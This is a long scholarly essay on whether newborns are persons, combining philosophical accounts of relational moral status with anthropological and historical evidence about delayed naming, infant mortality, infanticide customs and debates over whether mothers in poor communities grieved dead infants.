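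Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, requires less. She holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, whatever the child can do. Lindemann borrows Kittay's phrase "some mother's child" to describe how even a stranger should have seen Carla.

### Orphans and pets

Suppose the girl's mother had died giving birth, no relative had come forward and the nurses had time only to feed her. If other people's love made her a person, she would be less of one than a loved baby in the next cot, although she would need protection more.

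In 2020 the philosopher Prabhpal Singh argued that newborns differ from fetuses because they are the proper objects of parental responsibility. Critics in the Journal of Medical Ethics asked about orphans, who have no parents. Someone who shares Singh's view can answer that an orphan still ought to have somebody to look after her as a parent would. That seems right, but she ought to have this care because she is helpless and can suffer. These are facts about her, and a relationship she does not have cannot give her a claim to that care.

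Lindemann thinks that everyone, including strangers, has a duty to value any individual who could be held in personhood. She cites Kaspar Hauser, a youth who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828 and said he had grown up alone in a dark cell, as a warning of what happens when nobody does this. But if we have a duty to value an orphan before anyone has done so, she must already matter.

Kittay can say that an abandoned baby is still some mother's child. That protects the orphan, but it reduces the relationship to birth, and it is not obvious why birth alone should matter so much. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither Kittay's view nor McMahan's alone protects all the vulnerable infants that each philosopher wants to protect.

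Another solution is to count relationships that a baby could have. *The moral significance of being born* (2013) proposes that a newborn's moral worth may come partly from the fact that carers who support her development can, in principle, interact with her. This is as true of an orphan as of any other newborn, but it is not true of a fetus. Like Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account, this protects a baby whom nobody wants.

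Pets raise the opposite difficulty, since many are loved more than some children are. Lindemann's family fed their cat, played with him, told stories about him and took him to the vet, and he could do far more than Carla. Lindemann replies that a cat's body and way of life are too different from ours for him to join in human practices, whereas Carla was born into human relationships as a sister, daughter and grandchild. This explains why the family felt differently about her. But if the cat is not a person because he is not human, however much they love him, then being human matters more than being loved, and Lindemann's view faces some of the same questions as the kind view.

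The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock thinks consciousness gives a being some moral status and that being someone's child raises it. On this view, neither the pet nor the baby with anencephaly has the higher status, provided that such babies are never conscious. She still has to explain why having human parents should give one conscious being a higher status than another.

### A baby in an artificial womb

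In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia reported that they had kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, with an artificial placenta supplying oxygen. A similar device could one day help babies born too early for an incubator. The legal scholar Elizabeth Chloe Romanis calls a human being developing in such a device a "gestateling". She argues that a gestateling is neither a fetus, because it has left the woman's body, nor a newborn, because it does not breathe and its body still works like a fetus's.

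Nick Colgrove disagreed in the Journal of Medical Ethics, arguing that a baby whom doctors move from the womb to a device has been born and so has the same moral status as any other newborn. Elselijn Kingma later pointed out that "birth" covers two events that normally happen together. The baby leaves her mother's body, and her own body changes so that she can breathe and feed. The gestateling has left her mother's body, but her own body has not yet gone through those changes.

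The disagreement shows that the gestateling's status depends on why birth is thought to matter. If it matters because of Warren's argument about the woman's body, the gestateling should have a newborn's protection, since doctors can treat it without touching her. If it matters more as the entry into social life, the gestateling's position is less clear. Parents might watch it through the side of the bag and talk to it, but it could do little in return. If birth matters because breathing starts then, it is hard to say why that should count, since people don't value a newborn less for depending on a ventilator.

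A more distant possibility is a device that could grow an embryo from fertilisation. The embryo would have a separate body from the beginning, but few people who think early embryos lack a right to life would change their minds because this one was in a machine. So a separate body cannot be enough to give someone that right, though it can remove a powerful reason against protecting her.

Warren foresaw part of this problem. She objected to basing a fetus's rights on its ability to survive outside the womb, because artificial wombs might then end the right to abortion.

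### What babies understand about being cared for

Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, propose that infants understand care as a particular kind of relationship before they can talk. In their view, infants expect the relationship to be close, and they expect the bigger, more capable person to help the smaller one without needing anything in return.

In one experiment, infants of eight to ten months saw a woman and a puppet eat from the same slice of orange, which suggests closeness because they might share saliva. They also saw a second woman pass a ball back and forth with the puppet. When the puppet then sat between the two women and cried, the infants tended to look first at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to help. They did not do this when a different puppet cried.

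In a second experiment, infants watched a small animated character touch and dance with a large character and another small one, then become distressed. The infants looked first and longest at the large character. When the characters danced without touching, or when the distressed character was itself large, infants did not seem to expect anyone in particular to respond.

Infants also seem to work out who belongs to their social circle. In a third experiment, each infant watched a parent imitate the sounds of one puppet but not another. Both puppets then moved their mouths while a voice called the infant's name. The infants looked longer at the puppet their parent had imitated, but showed no such preference when the adult was someone else's parent.

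Some of these findings are preliminary, and nearly all the infants came from the United States, Canada or Europe. The researchers also infer what infants expect from where they look, a method used in the false-belief studies that later failed to replicate. Eight-month-olds have had months to learn, so the experiments do not show that a two-day-old understands anything about the nurse holding her.

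If the proposal is right, though, a baby takes part in relationships well before her first birthday. This supports accounts that treat her as a participant, but gives less support to the idea that her right to life comes from taking part. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that infants who are securely attached to their parents expect a large character to comfort a small crying one, while less secure infants may not. So a neglected baby might understand less about care, but we would not conclude that she deserves less of it.

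### A right, or a special duty?

A right to life holds against everyone, but relationships usually give reasons only to the people in them. If a baby's protection came only from her ties to other human beings, those ties would give no reason not to kill her to an outsider such as the intelligent Martian in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example.

One reply is that a stranger who kills the girl also wrongs her parents, who love her. That is true, but it is a reason to spare her for their sake, and it does not apply to the orphan. Another reply appeals to a relationship that she could have with anyone, including the Martian. This gives every stranger a reason to protect her, but the reason comes from her own capacity to respond to and learn from people who care for her. The account is still relational in one sense, because the capacity matters only for the relationships it makes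 possible, but it raises many of the same questions as accounts based on potential.

Porter argues that relationships cannot change a baby's moral status, but that they can change the moral context of an act and so help to make it wrong. Killing a newborn may therefore be wrong even if she has no right to life. Porter also thinks that parents have a special obligation to a child because they caused her to exist. This obligation would bind a father who feels nothing for his daughter as much as one who adores her.

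Special duties of this kind explain much that a right to life leaves out. The right forbids everyone to kill the girl, but it does not determine who must get up at night to feed her. If her parents abandon her at the hospital door, they fail in a duty that was theirs in particular. The nurse who finds her has to take her in despite having no tie to her.

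## Why do some societies wait to name a baby or call it a person?

The two-day-old girl has no name yet because her parents have not chosen one, but in some societies it would be too early to name her. The Bororo of Brazil, for example, usually wait five or six months. During that time, relatives feed and carry the baby but do not yet recognise her as a full member of the community.

In the meantime, the baby lacks social personhood, which is separate from a right to life. To understand the delay, we need to know people's reasons for it.

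### A survey of 200 cases

In *Babies Aren't Persons* (2013), the anthropologist David Lancy collected more than 200 descriptions of how people in particular places thought about infants. Most come from ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among the people they study. Others come from historians and archaeologists, and the oldest cases are burials from before farming began in Europe. Lancy grouped similar cases and looked for the reasoning they shared.

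Lancy was responding to the theory of John Bowlby, an English psychotherapist who argued in the 1950s that a young child needs a warm and continuous relationship with her mother to be mentally healthy. Some modern parenting advice goes much further and tells mothers to attend to a baby almost constantly. Lancy found little sign that mothers elsewhere had worried about giving a baby too little affection. He concluded that they were more afraid of becoming attached too soon to a baby who might die.

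His collection shows that many unrelated societies have delayed recognising infants, but he did not choose the cases at random, so we cannot tell from it what share of all societies did so. He also relied on other researchers' descriptions, often quoting only a sentence or two from each. His claim that "most societies" see infants as not yet persons goes further than this evidence allows.

### Six reasons to hold back

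Lancy describes six pressures that discourage families from investing too much in a newborn. The most obvious is the risk that the child will die. In the societies with usable records, between a fifth and a half of children died before they were five. Some parents among the Bajau, a seafaring people of Southeast Asia, could not remember how many children they had lost. The Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay sometimes left a sickly baby unnamed for weeks or months, explaining that this would make the loss hurt less if the baby died.

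Birth also endangers the mother. Among the Semai of Malaysia, childbirth caused 13 of 29 recorded deaths of women of childbearing age. In Ladakh, in the Himalayas, relatives feed a new mother well because the household depends on her work, and simply hope for the best for the baby.

Shared care is another pressure. In an earlier comparison of many societies, people other than the mother provided more than half of the care for about 40 per cent of infants. Hausa babies in West Africa tend to be most attached to whoever holds and plays with them most, who may not be the mother. Lancy infers that a very strong bond with the mother is less useful where relatives share the work or foster each other's children.

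Conflict within families can make open affection risky. Among the Dogon of Mali, a man could have several wives whose sons would later compete for land, and people widely believed that wives poisoned one another's children. Some West African parents also feared jealous spirits, and rolled a baby in cow dung so that the spirits would think it was not worth stealing. This precaution suggests that the parents wanted to keep the baby.

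Some families were also deciding whether to raise the baby, and a few societies allowed them to kill her only before she was named. They might decide against raising her if she was born before an older sibling was weaned, for instance, or if her paternity was in doubt.

The last pressure is that families valued children partly for their work, which lay years ahead. This does not by itself lead people to delay recognising a baby, since the Amish, one of Lancy's examples, welcome a newborn straight away as a "new woodchopper" or "little dishwasher".

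Explanations based on these pressures come mostly from anthropologists, while parents usually give reasons to do with the baby's body, kin or soul. Both can apply at once. The Fulani of Mali attribute some infant deaths to two illnesses they regard as supernatural. According to Sarah Castle, who studied them, these diagnoses move responsibility from the mother to the whole community. A mother can sincerely believe in the illness and also be spared blame because of it.

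### Not yet ripe

In the first of Lancy's three patterns of reasoning, people see the baby as unfinished. Women of the Nurzay, Pashtun nomads in Afghanistan, said that a newborn's flesh is unripe, like raw meat, and that tight wrapping makes it firm, like cooked meat. The Amele of Papua New Guinea warm their hands over a fire and press them on a newborn to strengthen her. Once she can hold up her head, they call her by a new term meaning "infant becomes stone".

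The Bororo similarly wait to hold the naming ceremony until a baby has "hardened" enough, usually at five or six months. The ethnographer Stephen Fabian writes that a child is "socially born" only through this ceremony. Because its timing depends on the baby's development rather than a fixed age, a child who developed slowly would presumably be named later.

The Wari' of western Brazil compare a baby to unripe fruit and describe her as "still being made". In a 1996 comparison of Wari' and North American ideas, Beth Conklin and Lynn Morgan write that the Wari' see the body as something other people make through care and food. In this view, a mother who breastfeeds her baby is helping to make a person as well as keeping her alive.

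In a chapter of *Gender in Amazonia and Melanesia*, edited by Gregor and Tuzin, Conklin argues that many Amazonian peoples think a person develops through relationships that physically change the body, and that this continues into adulthood. The Wari' believed that when a man killed an enemy outsider, the victim's blood entered the killer's body. He went into seclusion, lying in a hammock and restricting what he ate, so that the blood would make him grow stronger and healthier. Since a grown warrior was also unfinished, calling a baby unfinished did not set her apart from adults as sharply as it might seem.

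In Lindemann's view, a family holds a baby in personhood by responding to her. The Wari' believe that the family's work also produces the child's flesh and blood.

Similar ideas exist in modern cities. In *Persons in the Making*, Smørholm (2021) studied a township in Lusaka, Zambia, where people think a baby's human potential unfolds naturally if her relationships with others nurture it. International parenting programmes instead teach poor parents to stimulate their children's cognitive development.

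Among the Bariba of Benin, parents wait anxiously for a baby's first teeth, which usually appear at around six months. Lancy treats this as a kind of ripening, but it fits poorly with the other cases in this group. Carolyn Sargent, the ethnographer he quotes, writes that the teeth reveal whether the child's essence is human or witch. The parents seem to be waiting to find out what their baby already is, rather than waiting for it to become human.

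### Not yet joined to its kin

In the second pattern, people see the baby as still belonging to her mother's body, and she has to join the rest of the family. The Lepcha of the eastern Himalayas regarded a baby as still in the womb for three days after birth. Her parents kept up the precautions they had taken during pregnancy, and people called her a "rat-child" instead of using the word for a human child.

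Among the Tamang of Nepal, children belong to their father's clan, but a baby joins it only after three days. Until then, the men of the household usually stay away from the baby. The Soninké of West Africa hold two sets of rites. The first set separates the baby from her mother and includes proper treatment of the umbilical cord and placenta. The second joins her to her relatives. They exchange gifts, a griot (a traditional singer and historian) performs, and ritual leaders acknowledge the child.

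*The Wayao of Nyasaland*, an ethnography of the Yao people in what is now Malawi, describes customs that kept a newborn away from certain people. The Yao thought a girl just back from an initiation rite had a "hot" body that would give the baby a fever. A woman considered safe asked the mother's permission to hold the baby and gave her beads to pay a healer if the baby fell ill. If the baby died before her family presented her to the outside world, they buried her as they would a stillborn child.

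These rules may have had a practical benefit, since a newborn who meets fewer people is exposed to fewer infections. They also made the baby's first outing a public event, where anyone in the village could see that she had a father, a clan and relatives with duties towards her.

It is unclear how much a baby lacks before such a rite. A two-day-old Tamang baby has no clan, but that does not mean anyone doubts she is human. She is much like a British baby whose parents have not yet registered her birth. By contrast, people would not even call a Lepcha baby of the same age a human child. Lancy groups the two cases together, although only the Lepcha case seems to involve doubt about what the baby is.

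### Between two worlds

In the third pattern, the most common in the survey, people think the baby has come from a world of spirits, gods or ancestors and has not fully settled in this one.

The Ashanti of Ghana traditionally wait about eight days to name a baby. R. S. Rattray, who studied them in the 1920s, wrote that nobody was very certain during this time whether a newborn would turn out to be a human child. If the baby died during those days, people concluded that it was "never anything more than some wandering ghost".

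The Ashanti and the Bororo both wait to recognize a baby as a person, but the Ashanti are waiting for evidence and the Bororo are waiting for the baby to develop. If an Ashanti baby dies on the fifth day, people conclude that it was a ghost from the beginning. A baby who lives to the eighth day was presumably human from the beginning, and her relatives have now found this out. A Bororo baby changes over five or six months, and the naming ceremony then gives her a standing she did not have before.

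Elsewhere, people think the baby's soul has arrived but may leave. The Azande of central Africa kept a mother and her newborn in a hut for several days, partly so that the baby's soul would not get lost. The Punan Bah of Borneo saw a newborn as little more than blood, bones and flesh, and thought she became human as her soul gradually moved in. Adults never hit young children, because they believed a fright could drive the soul away. They thought the soul was more secure from about the age of four.

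Among the Mandok of Papua New Guinea, both parents of a newborn observed taboos so that the baby's inner self would stay in its body. New fathers could not carve, cut down trees or fish in deep water. If the baby cried for no obvious reason, people suspected that a parent had broken a taboo, and a ritual specialist came to call the inner self back.

People who share this idea can view the baby's character very differently. A Japanese saying describes a child as "one of the gods until the age of seven". The Korowai of New Guinea considered newborns demonic, partly because of their pale skin. The Yoruba of Nigeria believed that some children, called *abiku*, were born to die. Such a child missed its spirit companions and died to rejoin them, then might be born to the same parents and die again. This belief gave parents an explanation when they lost several babies in a row.

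Among the Aymara of the Andes, becoming a person depends on both a rite and the child's abilities. According to the archaeologist Bill Sillar, a child without a name and godparents still belongs to the mountain deities, but children become "truly human" only when they begin to walk and talk. A six-month-old who has a name and godparents is therefore not yet considered fully human.

### How long does the wait last?

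Researchers often report that a society delays personhood without saying when the delay ends. Lancy found a likely transition point in only 43 of the 200 cases. It fell within the first year in about 15 of these and between the ages of five and nine in 16.

Some of the examples he quotes show how wide the range is:

| People | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lepcha | After 3 days | People stop treating the baby as still in the womb |
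| Ashanti | About 8 days | People accept that the baby is human and not a ghost |
| Mandinka (West Africa) | 8th day | The family shaves the baby's head and fully recognises her as a member |
| Bororo | 5 to 6 months | The baby has hardened and receives a name |
| Bariba | First teeth | Parents learn whether the baby is human or a witch |
| Aymara | Walking and talking | The child becomes truly human |
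| Gusii (Kenya) | 6 or 7 years | The child reaches the age of "sense" |

The thresholds in the last column are not all of the same kind. A Mandinka baby becomes a full member of her family, which is different from proving that she is not a ghost. Lancy counts both as delayed personhood. Similarly, a British child might be christened at three months and get the vote at 18, and a visitor who asked when she became a full member of society could reasonably record either age.

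Recognition can also come in stages rather than at a single age. Among the Ovimbundu of Angola, a newborn gives the first sign of becoming a person when her skin darkens, on about the sixth or eighth day. She gives another sign when she first behaves sensibly, but she remains in some sense only a potential person throughout childhood.

The thresholds between five and nine depend mostly on what children can understand and do. The "sense" that the Gusii recognise at six or seven resembles the abilities that philosophers such as Tooley require for a right to life, but the consequences of lacking them are very different. Robert and Sarah LeVine, who studied the Gusii, report that a mother would seem eccentric if she held a conversation with a child who had not yet reached this age. Her neighbours would not conclude, however, that she could do as she liked with him.

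The first birthday therefore seems to be an unusual threshold. None of the living peoples Lancy quotes treats a child as becoming a person on that day. The Aymara come close, since many children take their first steps at around one, but talking takes longer. Early Mycenaean Greeks kept babies under a year old out of their organised cemeteries. They rarely admitted children under five or six either, so a first birthday made only a small difference even there.

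### The Korean first-birthday feast

The best-known first-birthday rite is Korea's *doljanchi*, which families have held for about six centuries, since the early Joseon period. Traditionally they laid out a table at home with rice, seaweed soup and pure water, and set rice cakes beside it. The mother or grandmother rubbed her palms together and prayed to a mountain god and to Samsin, a deity who watches over births and children, for the child to live long. The family did not share these rice cakes with outsiders, because that was supposed to bring the child bad luck.

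The child then sat in front of several objects and picked one up, and the choice was said to predict the child's future. A child who took the thread would live a long time, and one who took the writing brush would become a scholar. The Chinese have a similar first-birthday custom, from which the Korean one developed.

The Korean first-birthday feast seems to have celebrated survival, and there is little sign that it turned the baby into a person. Families made offerings to the deities of childbirth when a baby was born, and they held an earlier feast on the hundredth day. Koreans traditionally counted a baby as one year old at birth, so the count of her age did not begin at her first birthday. The prayers for a long life suggest that her relatives were relieved she had survived so far and worried about the years ahead.

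### A child's chances at birth and at one year

Parents had good reason to be relieved when a baby survived. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) combined death rates from 20 hunter-gatherer societies and 43 historical populations, and estimated that about 27 per cent of babies died in their first year and about 47.5 per cent died before puberty.

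Of 1,000 babies born in a society with these average rates, 270 would die before their first birthday and another 205 before puberty, leaving 525 alive.

At birth, a baby's chance of reaching puberty is 525 in 1,000, or about 53 per cent. At her first birthday it is 525 in 730, or about 72 per cent. About the same share of children die in the first year (27 per cent of babies) as in the next fourteen years combined (28 per cent of those who survive the first).

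Given these figures, families could save by waiting to hold a costly naming feast. If they held one for every baby at birth, 475 of the 1,000 feasts would be for children who died before puberty. If they waited a year, they would hold 730 feasts, 205 of them for such children.

These average rates are probably too low. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) explains that many societies kept no record of children who died soon after birth, and that small skeletons decay faster than large ones. If most of the missing deaths were those of young babies, reaching a first birthday improved a child's chances even more. If 350 of the 1,000 babies died in the first year and later risks stayed the same, the chance of reaching puberty would be about 47 per cent at birth and still 72 per cent at age one.

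A child's chances of growing up improve less over the first eight days. The figures do not include how many of the 270 died that early, but if a third did, 525 of the 910 babies still alive would reach puberty, or about 58 per cent. That is only five percentage points better than at birth, so an Ashanti family who named a baby on the eighth day would still have a considerable chance of losing her before puberty.

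A baby who lived eight days would still be past the most dangerous period. On the same assumption, about 11 of the 1,000 babies would die each day during the first eight days, compared with one every two days for the rest of the year. A short wait makes sense if people want to know whether a newborn will survive her birth, but a year makes more sense if they want to know whether she is likely to grow up.

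### Can death rates explain the delay?

High death rates explain why families everywhere might wait to name a newborn or call it a person, but not why some waited three days and others six years. Our World in Data stresses that child mortality was similar in very different societies. Among the hunter-gatherers in Volk and Atkinson's data, 26.8 per cent of babies died in their first year, almost exactly the share in the historical populations. If the danger was much the same everywhere, differences in custom must come largely from something else, such as what people believed about souls or how they traced descent.

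The later thresholds are especially hard to explain by the risk of early death, because most of that risk has passed by the age of six. Explanations based on a child's understanding and usefulness fit these cases better. A six-year-old can look after a younger brother, carry water and be held responsible for mistakes.

The risk that a baby would die could also lead people to hurry. In Bavaria in the late eighteenth century, about half of all children died before the age of 15. Catholic parents there usually had a baby baptised within a day or so of birth, because they feared for the soul of a child who died without it. If a baby was sickly, a Bavarian family would send for the priest at once, while an Ayoreo family might put off naming her, because the two families had different beliefs about what her death would mean.

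Lancy expects delays in naming babies or calling them persons to shrink as babies become safer, and thinks that in wealthy modern societies personhood now begins at conception or even earlier. Babies have become safer. Worldwide, fewer than 3 per cent now die in their first year and about 4 per cent die before 15. At these rates, surviving the first year raises a child's chance of reaching 15 only from about 96 to about 99 per cent.

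To test his prediction properly, researchers would have to follow the same societies over several generations and see whether recognition came earlier as fewer babies died. Most of the descriptions in his survey record a society at a single point in time. The Korean feast suggests that a custom can outlast the danger that made it important. Almost every Korean baby now reaches their first birthday, and many families still celebrate it with a large party, often in a hired hall and without the prayers.

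## Does a delayed name mean that the baby matters less?

Among the Netsilik, an Inuit people of Arctic Canada, a delayed name could mean that the baby mattered less. Parents had about four days to decide whether to raise a newborn, because she had to have a name by then. Lancy quotes the anthropologist Asen Balikci, who wrote that killing a named child was murder because people regarded her as "a social person". The two-day-old girl whose parents are still choosing a name would not yet have had that protection.

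The Korowai of New Guinea considered newborns demonic and did not regard any of them as human. According to the anthropologist Rupert Stasch, this was the main reason they did not think infanticide immoral.

Other peoples doubted the personhood of only certain babies. The Songye of central Africa thought that albino children, dwarfs and children with hydrocephaly were supernatural beings who had been in contact with sorcerers, and expected them to die. Lindemann's sister Carla also had hydrocephaly, but her family never doubted that she was a person.

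In such cases it is hard to know whether the belief leads to the killing or the other way round. Katherine Dettwyler, who worked in Mali, recorded an explanation of how people deal with evil spirits that look like children. They leave the child in the bush, where it is said to turn into a snake and slither away. When they return the next day and find it gone, they conclude that it was never a child. But the child would also be gone if an animal had taken it. Lancy thinks that denying a baby's personhood lets a community excuse infanticide, and parents who cannot care for a disabled child have a strong motive to accept the denial.

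The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed a woman no more than three living children and buried a fourth at birth. They said they did this because it was hard to find enough food, especially meat, a reason that did not depend on what the baby was. "We do not want to see hunger in their eyes," they told the anthropologist Charles Wagley.

### Japan's "returned" babies

In parts of Japan during the Edo period (1603 to 1868), many families killed newborns they did not want to raise. They called this *mabiki*, the word for thinning out seedlings, or "returning" the baby. The second term suggests that the baby had not fully left the world it came from, and could go back and perhaps be born again later. This seems to fit the saying that a child is one of the gods until the age of seven. Kuroda, quoted by Lancy, explains that young children died so easily that they could return to the gods and Buddhas at any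 time.

But the saying may be much younger than the practice. The historian Jun Shibata argued in 2013 that the saying does not appear in writings from before the modern era, and that twentieth-century folklorists made it famous as an ancient belief. If he is right, we cannot use the saying to infer what an Edo-period mother thought she was doing.

Many people at the time thought infanticide was terrible. Several regional governments banned it, kept registers of pregnancies and paid poor parents to raise their children. Some temples displayed pictures of a mother smothering her newborn while her shadow took the shape of a demon. "Returning" a baby may have been a euphemism for what everyone knew was a killing.

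### Separate graves and silent funerals

Lancy thinks the treatment of dead infants strongly supports his view that personhood came late. The Etruscans of Tarquinia seem to have kept children under about five and a half out of their main cemeteries. At Xaltocan, in Mexico, people buried children younger than four under room floors and inside walls. The Bagesu of Uganda threw dead babies into the bush.

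The last of these is hard to see as a mark of esteem, but a separate grave can have several meanings. The Mapuche of South America buried infants near the house because they thought a child buried there was harder to turn into a demon. The people of Xaltocan may also have wanted to keep their children close. For centuries, Christian churches refused to bury unbaptised babies in consecrated ground because of original sin, but they did not teach that killing one was permissible.

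Rules against mourning are ambiguous too. Among the Tonga of southern Africa, people were not supposed to mourn a child who died before she was named. When the mother wailed, the old women told her to hush because the child was only a ghost. The Chippewa of North America frowned on weeping for a dead infant because they feared that the sorrow would pass to the next child. Communities would hardly need such rules if the mothers of dead babies felt nothing.

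### The angel-babies of Alto do Cruzeiro

In *Mother love* (1994), the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes describes Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil where she worked as a medic in the 1960s. She found it easy to save babies with diarrhoea by giving them water with sugar and salt. It was much harder to get help from a mother who thought her baby was better off dead. She learned to ask first whether this was "a child worth keeping", and to keep her distance if the answer was no.

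The babies in most danger were pale and passive, sucked weakly and hardly cried. Their mothers thought these babies lacked the will to live and let them die *à míngua*, of slow neglect. Other babies had fits or sudden fevers that mothers believed would leave a child badly disabled. A woman called Rosália told Scheper-Hughes, "Treated, yes, the baby can live, but we do not treat it."

One household held a birthday party for a one-year-old girl, with a cake, balloons and a ruffled dress, while her four-month-old niece lay severely malnourished in a back room. The baby was dead by the next morning, and her coffin stood among the crumbs on the table where the cake had been.

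Women often said that it was a pity to see babies suffer and die, but Scheper-Hughes distinguishes pity from grief. She believed that the mothers were indifferent, not numb with shock. A mother might say cheerfully that it was better for the baby to die than for her or her friend to die. People told mothers not to cry, because tears would wet the wings of the "little angel" and stop her from flying to heaven.

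Scheper-Hughes thought these women were capable of love but held it back until a child seemed likely to live. She saw mothers greet the recovery of a "doomed" baby with joy and lasting affection. She blamed poverty and the constant expectation of death rather than the mothers. She first called the pattern "ethnoeugenic selective neglect" and later "mortal neglect". In *Death without Weeping* she calls both "unhappy terms".

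### What mothers in Ceará kept

Marilyn Nations and L. A. Rebhun replied in 1988 with evidence from Ceará, another state in north-eastern Brazil. They argued that outsiders could not understand a mother's reaction to a death without understanding local Catholicism, and that poor families often could not get medical care.

Nations interviewed mothers in six poor communities between 1979 and 1989, and 13 of the women gave further interviews in 2011. *Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa, 2015) analysed 58 of these accounts. Fifty-one of the mothers had lost 103 children under five between them. Nations taped the conversations with them in their sleeping quarters, away from their neighbours.

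In private, parents described grief that they hid in public. One mother's doctor had told her to burn her dead baby's blankets, but she could not do it. She put them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry. Others washed, ironed and kept the baby's clothes, or hung a photograph of the dead child by the door. Parents had sold a sewing machine, or the bicycle the father rode to work, to buy medicine. Some mothers thought that grieving for less than seven years showed too little care.

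These accounts undermine some of Scheper-Hughes's evidence. She had taken processions of children carrying a small coffin as a sign that people learned to find infant death commonplace. Mothers in Ceará stayed away because custom left burials to men and people thought the sight would be too painful. Families often buried infants at crossroads in the hope that passers-by would baptise them, though a stranger might take such graves as a sign that the babies had not counted. Cemeteries also turned away children without certificates. One mother remembered that a birth certificate cost the equivalent of $40 and a death certificate $25, which no poor father would pay.

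It is harder to show that no mother withheld care. A woman may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that she let her baby die, and Scheper-Hughes had seen mothers refuse help. Nations and colleagues report another study from Ceará, in which the mothers of 27 of 127 dead infants said that the baby had been "doomed", and refused hospital care. But refusing a hospital was not always neglect. Mothers said that hospitals kept them from their babies and treated the babies without their consent, and one woman said that people suspected anyone who took a child there of wanting to avoid the work of caring for it.

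Nations and colleagues also point out that infant deaths in the region fell from 97 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2010, though they know of no campaign to change mothers' attitudes. This decline fits Scheper-Hughes's explanation too. If mothers neglected weak babies because they were poor and expected them to die, neglect should have become rarer as conditions improved.

The two groups of mothers may also have differed, since one lived in a region of sugar plantations and the other in one of small farms and cattle. But the same mother could have left a baby untreated because she thought the baby could not be saved, then cried over the blankets. Mayblin (2012), in *The Madness of Mothers*, adds that people in north-eastern Brazil themselves argue about whether a woman naturally loves her children. In a comment published with *Cumbered Cries*, Mayblin agrees that Scheper-Hughes misread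 the funerals but doubts that this discredits her whole argument.

### Grief and infanticide in the same place

Einarsdóttir (2004), in *Tired of weeping*, tested the same idea through fieldwork from 1993 to 1998 in the Biombo region of Guinea-Bissau, West Africa. The Papel people she studied were very poor and lost many children. She rejects the assumption that mothers in such places protect themselves by neglecting their babies and not mourning them. In her introduction, she calls the weeping of mothers "an unmistakable sign of how vulnerable the life of a child is".

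Infanticide also occurs in Guinea-Bissau. *Children without Humanness* (Favarato, 2021) examines the ritual killing there of babies whom people believe to be spirits rather than humans. Mothers can therefore mourn their babies deeply even in a society whose beliefs allow people to kill some babies.

In a 2012 conference paper, Einarsdóttir compared Biombo with a neonatal intensive care unit in Iceland. In both places, experts sort newborns into categories, and a baby's category can have serious consequences. Most people accept this system as legitimate, but they still find the decisions difficult, dispute some of them and worry about mistakes.

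### Did European parents once care less?

Historians of Europe have had a similar debate. In *Centuries of Childhood* (1960), the French historian Philippe Ariès argued that medieval Europeans had little idea of childhood as a separate stage of life. He thought that parents could not let themselves become too attached to their children because so many died. Much of his evidence came from paintings, clothes, games and schools.

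For *Forgotten Children* (1983), Linda Pollock read hundreds of British and American diaries and autobiographies from 1500 to 1900 to see what parents had written about their own children. Parents in every century worried when their children were ill and grieved when they died, and she found no point at which parental indifference gave way to love. Most of the writers were educated and fairly well off, so she could learn much less about the poor. Ariès had warned that having no idea of childhood did not mean having no affection for children.

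Even devoted parents did not grieve equally for every child. Ralph Josselin, a clergyman in Essex, lost a ten-day-old son in 1648 and an eight-year-old daughter in 1650. He wrote in his diary that the family had not yet grown so attached to the baby, but the girl's death devastated him. His son already had a name, so a delayed name cannot explain the difference. Josselin had known his daughter for much longer.

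### Newborns who know more than adults

Some peoples respect a baby more because they believe she has just come from another world. Alma Gottlieb spent about 700 hours with infants in Beng villages in Côte d'Ivoire in the summer of 1993. She held many of them while she interviewed their mothers, and recorded what the infants did during timed observations.

The Beng think that babies are reincarnated ancestors who remember the afterlife and miss it, as Gottlieb (2000) explains in *Where Have All The Babies Gone?*. If a baby keeps crying, adults assume she wants something from her earlier existence. Her parents ask a diviner, who consults spirits that understand her, and then try to give her what she wants. In the Beng view, babies are trying to communicate, but adults are too unenlightened to understand them. The Beng also think that children gradually lose their knowledge of the afterlife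 as they grow.

*Promoting an Anthropology of Infants* (Gottlieb, 2012) describes a visit to a neighbour whose two-day-old daughter would not feed. Another woman spoke directly to the baby and urged her to drink. After an earlier birth, dozens of villagers had lined up within minutes to congratulate the mother.

In his survey, Lancy quotes Gottlieb's statement that Beng newborns have just emerged from the land of the dead, and adds that those who die are seen as still living there. Yet Gottlieb also writes that the Beng credit newborns with "a tremendous degree of both personhood and knowledge". Both descriptions could be accurate if a Beng newborn is a person who has not fully left the land of the dead. For the Beng, attachment to the spirit world does not make someone less than a person.

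People in Ng'ombe, the Lusaka township where Smørholm (2021) did her research, also think that newborns are closer to the dead than to the living. They believe that each baby is born with an ancestral spirit and has insights that adults lack. A senior member of the community described newborns as "pure as the angels" and said they had "the wisdom of the dead". As a baby begins to pay more attention to her mother, she gradually joins the living, and her family marks the change with several rituals. Meanwhile, her parents, who often cannot afford enough food or medicine, struggle to keep her alive.

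When a baby dies in the township of Ng'ombe, the mother often stays silent. In *Suffering Peacefully* (2016), Smørholm argues that the silence follows local ideas about death, what a person is and how to stay mentally well. It may hide a mother's feeling that she failed her child, and may also express care for the baby. An observer at the funeral could easily mistake the silence for indifference, but Smørholm spent a long time in the township and learned that mothers and older siblings mourn.

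### How far to trust the survey

Lancy's cases were not a random sample, and few of the people who described them had set out to study babies. In 2000 Gottlieb could find only two full-length ethnographies that each focused on the infants of one society. Her own early fieldwork had been mostly about adults, and when she reread her notes, she found rules and beliefs about children but very little about what people actually did. A researcher with such notes could report that a Tonga baby had no funeral without knowing how long the mother wept.

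Lancy's choice of sources also matters. For lowland South America, he lists a study by Scheper-Hughes but not the reply by Nations and Rebhun. He quotes Einarsdóttir's book on the Papel for its account of sorcery, which he treats as one reason to keep a baby at a distance. But the book argues that Papel mothers love and mourn their children.

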